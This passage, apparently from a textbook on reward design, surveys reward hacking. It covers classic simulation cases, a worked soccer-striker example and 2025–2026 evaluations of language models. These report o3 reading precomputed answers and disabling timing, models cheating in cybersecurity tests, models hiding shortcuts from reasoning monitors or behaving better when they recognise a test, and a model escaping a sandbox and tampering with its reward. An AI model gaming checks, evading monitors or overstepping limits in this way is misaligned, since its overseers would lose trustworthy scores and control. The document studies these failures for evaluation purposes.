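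A corrected measure can still be exploited. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better, which surprised Krcah enough that he watched them. They were long poles with a few large blocks on top, and they toppled head first while swinging their feet into the air.

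Neither score measured whether the whole body had left the ground. To measure that, Krcah would have needed to use the height of the lowest block at each moment. A toppling pole would then score close to zero, because its head comes down as its foot goes up and some block is always near the ground.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. If both blocks are equally tall, that face is one block's height up whether the red block is stacked correctly or turned upside down on the table. The agent flipped the block, which is much easier than stacking it.

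They write that a better measure would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The flipped block fails both conditions. A reviewer could have caught the fault by looking for a bad outcome that gets the same reward as a good one.

Designers may also leave something out of a reward because the agent can't sense it. In 2004 researchers rewarded a small Lego Mindstorms robot for staying on a marked path. Its three actions were going forward, left and right, so they expected it to follow the path to the end. But it could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating between two combinations of movements, and it learned to go back and forth on the straight stretch at the start, since the reward didn't depend on progress. The robot's sensors were too limited to measure its position, so the researchers couldn't reward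 that and instead added a reward for choosing to move forward.

### Appearance judged instead of fact

In 2017 researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects using human feedback instead of a written reward function. People watched pairs of short clips filmed from a single camera and chose the one that came closer to a successful grasp. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it.

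Everything along one line of sight lands on the same spot in a camera's picture, so a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. The cleaning robot that closes its eyes blocks its own camera, but here the hand misled the people judging the clips. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers, who fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate.

Reward code can make the same mistake as a person. One *NetHack* task asks the agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The reward code checked whether the Oracle's picture was next to the agent. An agent trained by Martin Klissarov and colleagues stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. Eating one makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen changes its appearance at each step. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle,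 which satisfied the check.

The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts by this measure, and the researchers learned why only when they studied how it had played. Earlier agents had trained on the same task without finding the trick. Klissarov's team suspected that its method made the agent explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game. If so, the next agent may still exploit a reward that several others have failed to exploit.

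### Loopholes in the test or the environment

GenProg repairs programs by digital evolution, scoring each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues describe an evaluation in which GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

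A list is in order if no number is greater than the one after it, so an empty list passes because it has no numbers to break this rule. The list 1, 1, 1 would also pass, whatever the input was. The tests should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

In other experiments, GenProg's score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files with the correct output, and the scoring code gave every candidate full marks because it had nothing to compare against. By Everitt and colleagues' definition this is tampering, because the program interfered with the information its score depended on. In a third project, the researchers limited how much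 processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Each time, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour.

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy VII published a program that learned to play Nintendo Entertainment System games. It looked for numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise while Murphy played, then chose button presses that made them rise. When it was about to lose in *Tetris*, it paused the game indefinitely, since nothing could get worse while the game was paused. To prevent this, a designer could remove the pause button or reward only games that end.

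An environment can have a loophole even when the reward is right. In an early version of the StarCraft battles, the researchers rewarded agents without the extra points for damage. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards went up and the team thought training was going as planned. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in computer player, which was "pretty competent", then took control of the units and won the battles for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

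A reviewer can look for loopholes of this kind by asking how an agent might get the full reward without doing any work. Empty output, missing files, a stopped clock and outside help are good cases to check first.

### A tournament rule that made an own goal pay

People respond to a faulty score in much the same way. On 27 January 1994, Barbados played Grenada in a qualifying match for soccer's Caribbean Cup. Barbados had to win by at least two goals to advance ahead of Grenada. The organisers had decided that the first goal in extra time would win the match and count as two. Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute.

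| Score at the end of normal time, Barbados first | Result |
|---|---|
| 3–1 | Barbados goes through |
| 2–1 | Grenada goes through |
| 2–2 | Extra time, in which one goal for Barbados makes it 4–2 |
| 3–2 | Grenada goes through |
| 2–3 | Grenada goes through |

At 2–1, Barbados had only a few minutes to score a third goal. Its players deliberately put the ball into their own net instead, making the score 2–2, so that they would have all of extra time to score one goal. Grenada could now go through by scoring at either end, because it would advance even if it lost 3–2. Its players tried to score an own goal, and Barbados's players defended both goals. Normal time ended at 2–2. Barbados then scored in extra time and went through, with an official result of 4–2.

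The own goal made sense only because a goal in extra time counted double. If it had counted as one goal, Barbados would have won by a single goal and still been eliminated.

The players understood the aim of soccer, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which had only its score to guide it. They still scored an own goal and defended their opponents' goal because the tournament rules rewarded them for it. So an agent that understands the task may still follow a faulty reward. As an easy check, a designer can ask an experienced player how they would play if only the proposed score counted.

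### A striker that fell over

Strange behaviour isn't always reward hacking. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a simulated soccer striker that lines up a shot. The goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs, and the striker dances sideways, waves an arm and falls over. Adam Gleave, who led the research, told Filan (2020) that the striker fails to kick the ball and only sometimes falls.

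In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took soccer strikers that another team had trained for hundreds of millions of steps against ordinary goalkeepers. They then trained a new goalkeeper for 20 million steps to beat one of these strikers, which did no further learning. The striker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, as long as it stays near its goal. The new goalkeeper never stood up, and it won because seeing it lie in contorted positions made the striker malfunction.

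They showed this by hiding the opponent from the victim. Their clearest figures come from another game, in which a runner has to get past a blocker.

| Runner | Loses to an ordinary blocker | Loses to the blocker trained to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Can't see its opponent | 78% | 1% |

Being able to see helps the runner against an ordinary blocker but badly hurts it against the specially trained one. The opponent's unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain this, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. In the soccer game, goalkeepers like these won 30 to 50% of the shootouts, still far fewer than the trained goalkeeper.

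The striker was not hacking its reward, because its reward went down when it failed to score. A reward for scoring matched its task well. Its training had not prepared it for this opponent, so the remedy was more training with the same reward. In the running game, practice against the trained blocker cut that blocker's wins from about 87% to around 10%, but Gleave and colleagues could then train another blocker that won by tripping the runner.

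Whether the goalkeeper was reward hacking depends on what its designers wanted. They wanted an opponent that would find the striker's weaknesses, and the reward for winning produced one. If they had wanted a goalkeeper that saves shots, the same reward would have been a poor measure, and lying on the ground would have been reward hacking, like pausing the *Tetris* game.

### How far to trust the stories

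One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure is possible. CoastRunners, for example, shows that a game's own score does not always reward good play. Similar cases across different training methods also suggest that the fault lies in the measure rather than in one algorithm. Dharna and colleagues note that agents trained by reinforcement learning later exploited the shape of their bodies much as Sims's falling creatures did.

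These reports can't show how often rewards fail, because they leave out the projects in which nothing went wrong. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by April 2020. That would be a failure rate of one in ten if the examples came from 600 projects, but one in a thousand if they came from 60,000.

Collectors also choose stories because they are surprising. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on research mailing lists, received 90 and published 32 in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once it has happened. A reviewer who thinks the flipped brick was easy to predict may be overconfident about spotting the next case.

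Selection can also hide failures, because subtle ones are less likely to be reported than obvious ones, such as a boat that keeps catching fire. In the striker table, a striker that tracks back has a goal difference only 0.1 worse than one that attacks normally, and few people would notice or write about it.

The details of these cases also change as people retell them. Krakovna and colleagues write that the CoastRunners agent received a shaping reward for hitting blocks, but in OpenAI's own account the reward was the game's score. This affects the fix because a designer can remove a shaping reward and keep the original reward, but removing the game's score would have left this agent with no reward.

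The 2026 collection was partly meant to address this problem. In their call for contributions, Dharna and colleagues wrote that researchers usually pass such stories on orally, so "we do not know to what extent they are true". They count 16 of the 26 published accounts as new, with details from the scientists involved. They took the other 10 from interviews, papers and posts, and sometimes contacted the researchers for details. They also list each account's source.

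News reports in 2023 suggested that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had hired a person on its own initiative to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. The full report by the model's evaluators shows that a researcher suggested hiring someone, supplied the account and did the clicking. The model did come up with its own lie, telling the worker that it had a vision impairment.

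Some accounts still contain errors. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it as a web game in its own Universe software. A firsthand account can also describe correctly what an agent did without explaining why. In one of the new accounts, a program meant to challenge two agents fairly seemed to make the task easier for one and harder for the other, and the researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart.

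### Checking the striker's reward

The engineer can now compare the reward for preventing goals with these cases.

| Check | Case | The striker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent collect the same points repeatedly? | The CoastRunners boat | No. The highest possible return is 0. |
| Does a bad outcome get the same number as a good one? | The flipped brick | Yes. A 0–0 draw and a 5–0 win both earn 0. |
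| Does the reward depend on how things look? | The robot hand | Not in a simulator that counts goals exactly. |
| Can the agent get full marks without doing the task? | The paused *Tetris* game | Possibly, depending on the simulator. |
| Would a person play badly for this score? | Barbados against Grenada | Yes. A striker paid only for goals prevented would have no reason to attack. |
| Does the bad behaviour score well? | The striker that fell over, which scored badly | Yes. Kicking the ball out of play earns −0.5, and attacking normally earns −1.2. |

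The reward fails three of the checks. Its main fault is that it doesn't count goals scored. Comparing a 0–0 draw with a 5–0 win would have revealed this before training began.

The result of the *Tetris* check depends on what the simulator does when the ball leaves the pitch. Suppose the match ends because the engineer didn't want to program throw-ins. A striker that kicks the ball out in the first few seconds would then concede almost no goals, so its return would be close to 0, which is better than any return in the striker table.

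Rewarding goal difference instead wouldn't fully close this loophole. Ending the match at once would earn about 0, compared with +0.4 for attacking normally, so a skilled striker would have a reason to play on. But a beginner that wanders earns −1.0 and one that chases the ball earns −0.4, so both would do better by ending the match. They could learn to do that long before they learned to attack. The engineer would have to program the throw-ins as well as change the reward.

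## Testing whether a trained agent does the task or only scores well

A reward can pass every check against known failures and still have a flaw that appears only when an agent is trained on it. A high proxy return doesn't reveal the flaw, because an agent can get one either by doing the task well or by exploiting the measure. Engineers therefore have to test the agent as well as the reward, preferably during training.

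### Keeping back a better measure

The engineer first needs a measure that tracks the task more closely than the proxy does. This measure can be slow or expensive because a test needs only a small sample of episodes, while training needs a reward for every episode. For the striker, suppose the measure is goal difference in full-length matches against teams the striker has never played.

The engineer needs more matches to detect a smaller fault. If goals arrive at random at a steady rate, a common approximation in soccer, the variance of the goal difference in one match equals the average number of goals scored plus the average number conceded. The table shows roughly how many matches two strikers must each play before the gap between their average goal differences is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

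| Striker compared with one that attacks normally | Gap in goal difference | Matches for each striker |
|---|---|---|
| Kicks the ball out of play | 0.8 | 21 |
| Camps in own penalty area | 0.7 | 30 |
| Tracks back | 0.1 | 1,960 |

The engineer can detect a striker that ruins the team's attack within a few dozen matches. Tracking back also makes the team worse, but only slightly, so the engineer would need about 2,000 matches with each striker to be confident of the difference.

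This measure has to stay out of the reward, or it becomes another target. Using it to choose between agents also tends to overstate how good the chosen agent is. If 100 equally good strikers, all attacking normally, play 20 matches each, luck alone will make the one with the best results look about 0.9 goals per match better than it is. The engineer can correct this by testing the chosen striker in a new set of matches.

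A second measure adds little if cheating and other failures produce the same result on it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, compares three detectors: tests hidden from the agent, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally. One likely reason is that a program can also fail a hidden test because of an honest mistake.

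### Plotting the two measures together

Suppose training takes the striker through the six rows of the striker table, one row per week. The team concedes fewer goals every week, but its goal difference peaks at +0.4 in the third week and then drops to +0.3, −0.3 and −0.4. A plot of the two measures would show both improving at first, then goal difference getting worse while goals conceded keeps improving. The geometry of policies predicts this rise and fall in goal difference.

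An engineer who measured goal difference only in the second and sixth weeks would get −0.4 both times. The striker had learned to attack and then stopped, but these two measurements would make it seem to have learned nothing about winning. Weekly checks would show the peak if each covered enough matches. With 30 matches a week, the drop from +0.4 to +0.3 is far too small to notice, and the first clear warning comes in week five. A saved copy of the striker from week three would be useful at that point.

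### Watching what the agent does

Unusually high scores are a good place to look for exploits, since an exploit that works raises the score. The engineer can learn little about the striker from a single match, because a team with an ordinary striker concedes 1.2 goals per match on average and by chance concedes none in about 30% of its matches. Over 20 matches, that team concedes about 24 goals, give or take 5, while a team whose striker kicks the ball out of play concedes about 10. Superb defending could also produce a total of 10, so the engineer has to watch some of the matches to find out the cause.

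An engineer who investigates only high scores will find only tricks that succeed. A striker that tries to kick the ball out of play but often slices it to an opponent may concede as many goals as an ordinary one. The engineer should therefore also watch some randomly chosen matches. Watching one match is enough to notice a striker that kicks the ball away whenever it comes near. If the striker uses a trick in only 2% of matches, 20 random matches have a one-in-three chance of including the trick, and the engineer would have to watch about 150 to raise that chance to 95%.

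Finally, the engineer can change the conditions. If the striker's team starts 1–0 down with ten minutes left, a striker that has learned to win should attack harder, while one that has learned to avoid conceding will keep kicking the ball out. The engineer could also choose an opponent so strong that no striker could hold it to fewer than three goals by playing normally. If that opponent scores only once, the striker is probably preventing goals in some other way.

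*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that language models with exploit rates near zero on standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions, and suggests that their training suppresses reward hacking only when they can find an honest solution. A test of only easy tasks would miss this reward hacking.

### Stronger agents and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic experiment on how the true reward changes as agents become more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxies for the true rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and flying a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with another, and one measured traffic only near a merge.

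They trained agents on each proxy and then scored them on the true reward. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Task | Proxies | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

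One of the abrupt drops happened in a task where cars join a highway. The true reward was for short journeys, and the proxy reward was for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Agents with larger networks left their car stopped on the ramp, so nobody on the highway had to slow down.

Average speed rises when one car stops and the others drive faster, because a single stationary car hardly lowers it. Suppose 19 cars slow to 45 kilometres per hour to let a twentieth join at the same speed, so the average is 45. If the twentieth car stops instead and the others drive at 50, the average is 47.5, even though the passenger in the stopped car never gets to work.

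Pan and colleagues call such a jump a phase transition. It is hard to predict because the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour, so earlier results show no gradual decline to extrapolate. A striker might likewise go straight from tracking back to kicking the ball out of play. Between two checks, the team would start conceding 0.4 fewer goals per match, but its goal difference would fall by 0.7 per match.

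Factors other than network size also lowered the true reward. With one *Riverraid* proxy, the true and proxy rewards rose together at first, but the true reward eventually fell as training continued. In the traffic task, letting agents choose their acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each agent. In most cases it was clearly positive, even for fully trained agents, and it was negative for only one proxy, average speed at the highway merge. An engineer who relied on correlation would therefore have approved several of the harmful proxies.

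The insulin result depends on the choice of true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues measured the true reward by the patient's expected costs, with $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' extra insulin cost more than the prevented visits saved. A patient who cared more about safety than money might still prefer the larger networks.

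Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could flag bad agents without seeing the true reward. Each of these detectors compared an agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had already judged acceptable. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. On the pandemic agents, one detector scored 88.1% and another 45.2%. Every reported detector scored below 60% on at least one set of agents. Each set had only 10 to 23 agents, so these figures are rough.

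Such a detector measures how unusual an agent's behaviour is. If normal attacking is the approved behaviour, it will probably flag the striker that kicks the ball out, but also one that has found a better way to attack.

The experiment is strong evidence that a proxy can fail suddenly as agents improve. But the researchers wrote these proxies to be faulty, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

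Later researchers have mostly studied language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, note that most known cases were discovered after the fact, in leading commercial systems that outsiders can't easily experiment on. They converted a classic set of grid-world safety tests into text so that they could test language models under controlled conditions.

### A reward model checked against a stronger one

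In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how far developers can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. They needed a better measure to compare the reward model with. Asking people to judge huge numbers of answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the "gold" reward.

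Gao and colleagues used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the language model's answers with the gold model.

The two optimisation methods were reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

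The decline followed a simple pattern. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward was close to

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α describes the early gain and β the later loss. For reinforcement learning it was close to d(α − β log d). In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives these results.

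| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 150 answers gives the best result here. Choosing from 60,000 takes 400 times as much work and gives a worse result than choosing from 10, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score.

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, and larger models allowed more improvement before the decline. Forecasting therefore looks more feasible here than in Pan and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that the gold reward averaged over many kinds of answers, which could go wrong at different points, whereas the car in Pan's experiment either merged or stopped.

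The gold model was a stand-in for human judges. An answer that both it and the proxy wrongly scored highly would have counted as a success, so real quality may have started to fall before the gold score did. Human ratings can decline too. Pan and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which over-optimising a reward model for summaries led to summaries that people rated as worse.

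### How METR found cheating

Gao and colleagues could score every answer twice, but testers of finished commercial models usually have only the score and a record of what the model did. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes searching such records from its programming and AI research tasks. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. It found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing.

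On HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs. On the research tasks in RE-Bench, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which works out at about 30%, and on one of those tasks it eventually happened in every run. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Those tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. (The figures are for an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released one.)

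METR used two methods to find suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, reviewers looked for abnormally high scores. When they found hacking in a task, they read every run of that task and found far more cases, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't raised the score. This method didn't suit HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1 and many tasks are pass or fail, so METR had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the runs and report possible cheating.

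Both methods raised many false alarms, so people had to review what they flagged. False alarms are hard to avoid when hacking is rare. Suppose a monitor catches every hack but flags 5% of honest runs (an invented rate). If 0.7% of 1,000 runs were hacks, it would flag those 7 and about 50 honest runs, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

The methods also missed cases. METR tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and confirmed five reward hacks.

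| | Monitor flagged it | Monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| High score flagged it | 2 | 1 |
| High score missed it | 2 | Unknown |

The overlap between the two methods allows a rough estimate of how many hacks both missed. The monitor caught two of the three hacks that had high scores, or two-thirds. If it caught the same share of all hacks, the four it found imply a total of six, one more than the two methods found together. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. The calculation also assumes that the two methods miss hacks independently, but a failed attempt that looks innocent could easily escape both. METR says that its counts may be significant underestimates.

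Some cases were hard to classify even after a person had read them. On one programming task, the model often assumed the answers were somewhere on the computer and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training.

o3 often seemed able to recognise that it was cheating. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat hardly helped. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints the results for one task, with 20 runs for each version of the instructions. o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs with the original wording and again in 80% after METR added a request not to cheat. The rate was 95% when METR asked for methods that the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the rise to 95% is only three extra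 runs and may be chance.

### Results from 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a test of five newer models. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system and were allowed to hack only the intended target. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives each model's cheating rate over 475 runs.

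| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but it could easily explain the order of the three OpenAI models. AISI treats the rates as lower limits because the language model that monitored the runs may have missed some attempts. People also review the runs behind AISI's published capability scores, and as far as AISI knows, no successful cheating remains in those.

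One task turned out to be impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model kept trying to cheat and set off a security alert when it tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. In the same month, OpenAI agents got out of a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

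*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, from May 2026, covers less dramatic situations. Each of its eight settings lets the model score well in a way nobody intended. A customer service model can send its rating link only to friendly customers. A sales model can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. In a data-entry task, one instruction file is empty, and the model knows that the scoring program checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. The model can report the empty file or invent an answer.

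Every leading model tested, most of them from 2025, exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

The study also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. (A rise of 170% would take a rate of 10% to 27%.) The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that more optimisation often makes a faulty measure worse. But part of the increase may come from greater skill, since some of the models, before this training, struggled to get far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat.

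Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed the task more often at high effort than at low, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. AISI found no clear trend with capability. The results are compatible because the paired comparison starts from the same model each time, whereas AISI compared finished models that had gone through different alignment training.

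The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and keeps the test items private so that developers don't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results and details of the method.

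| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between that interval and 62.8% is much too large to be chance.

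Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Why the rates can't be compared

The tests behind these figures differ in what the agent had to do, what counted as cheating and how the testers looked for it. METR got both 0.7% and about 30% from the same model in the same year, so the figures of 30% in 2025 and 0.8% in 2026 don't show that cheating fell.

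| Test | Tasks | What counts | How testers find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Programming and AI research | Exploiting the scoring or setup for a high score | High scores or a monitor, then human review |
| *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* | Eight settings with a known opportunity | One specified exploit in each | Fixed rules for each setting |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Attempts to break the rules or leave the task's scope | A monitor |
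| Gray Swan | Ordinary work in 25 scenarios | Fooling the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary | The company's own private benchmark |

The same model can have very different rates of reward hacking on two tests just because one offers more chances to hack. A model that takes half its chances will hack in 50% of runs if every run offers one, but in only 1% if one run in fifty does.

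The measured rate of reward hacking also depends on how it is defined. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but a monitor built to detect tampered scores might not flag it. AISI counts failed attempts, and a test that counts only successes would give a lower rate for the same runs.

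The cheating rate for the same runs also depends on which total it is divided by. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of runs, but passed only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore occurred in 37.1% of passes, or in 15.4% of all runs if only cheating in runs that passed is counted. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the gap comes from the different totals, but even the 3.4% for successful runs is far lower.

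How often the striker kicks the ball out also depends on whether the rate is measured per touch or per match. If it kicks the ball out on 30 of its 60 touches in every match, it does so on 50% of its touches and in 100% of its matches.

Comparisons within one test are much safer if every model gets the same tasks, tools and instructions, though the result applies only to those tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon scored 62.8% and 8.0%, so a buyer can't infer one model's behaviour from another's just because the same company made both.

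### Whether fewer visible shortcuts mean better aims

A low measured rate of cheating can mean that training has taught an agent to do the task as its users intend. It can also mean that the agent cheats in ways the test doesn't detect, or behaves well only under conditions like those of the test. Users benefit from good behaviour in all the situations the test covers, whatever the reason for it, but the reason affects what the agent will do elsewhere.

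Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning the ones it takes. In an invented example, the model takes 40 shortcuts per 100 tasks both before and after the penalty is introduced, but it mentions 30 of them before and only 10 after. Someone who measured progress by reading the reasoning would wrongly conclude that shortcuts had fallen by two-thirds.

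METR warned of a similar effect in 2025. If a developer penalises every hack a monitor catches, hacks the monitor misses still earn full reward, so training favours them. METR cited OpenAI's finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in ways that were harder for the monitor to detect. METR therefore said that if blatant reward hacking stopped, it would need to check more carefully before concluding that developers had solved the problem.

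Reading the reasoning isn't reliable even without such a penalty. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 28% of hacking episodes included no explicit written rationale. AISI found that models often wrote no reasoning about the action that counted as cheating. Sometimes a model did consider whether an action would be cheating, and took it anyway. Asking models afterwards wasn't reliable either, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

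Instructions can change the kind of cheating as well as the amount. Kouremetis found that increasingly strict warnings reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest warning, and four cheated more under some of the warnings. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure, so a monitor that checked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

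Another difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. The May 2026 study found that models very occasionally wrote that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers treated this as a lower limit, because they could see little or none of most models' reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. The study also cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it when researchers suppressed its tendency to say that it was being tested. So at least part of that model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them.

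Counting an agent's shortcuts can't easily show whether it is trying to please its grader or help its user, because both aims lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards helpful work. One possible test is to teach a model that its grader and its users want different things. Whichever preference the model then follows would be evidence of whom it is trying to satisfy.

Such a test could give more direct evidence of a model's aims than a cheating rate does, because neither choice has to involve an obvious shortcut. Repeating it on copies saved at different stages of training could show whether the model increasingly chooses what the grader favors. The test would work only if the model believed what it had been taught, which the tester would have to check separately.

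The striker can show the same false improvement without writing any reasoning. Suppose the engineer subtracts a point whenever a program detects a deliberate kick out of play. The striker may learn to dribble the ball over the touchline instead. The program would then detect no deliberate kicks, but the team would still score 0.1 goals and concede 0.5 per held-back match, a goal difference of −0.4.

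## Repairing the reward or limiting how hard it is optimised

Developers have more reason to repair a faulty reward when they are training a language model than when they are training a soccer striker. A striker that kicks the ball out of play loses its team a few matches, while a language model that learns to exploit its rewards may go on to misbehave in tasks it never trained on.

### What happens if the faults stay

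*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately left the faults in place. A language model's training environment is a task together with the program that scores it. Researchers trained a model in the size class of Claude Opus on 80 environments from Anthropic's own training. Models had exploited each environment in a real training run, or reviewers had found it to be exploitable.

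The researchers then gave the model simulated cybersecurity tests that drew on real incidents from that summer. Another language model made up the result of every command, so the attacks could do no damage. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the sealed-off computer it was supposed to stay in, and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

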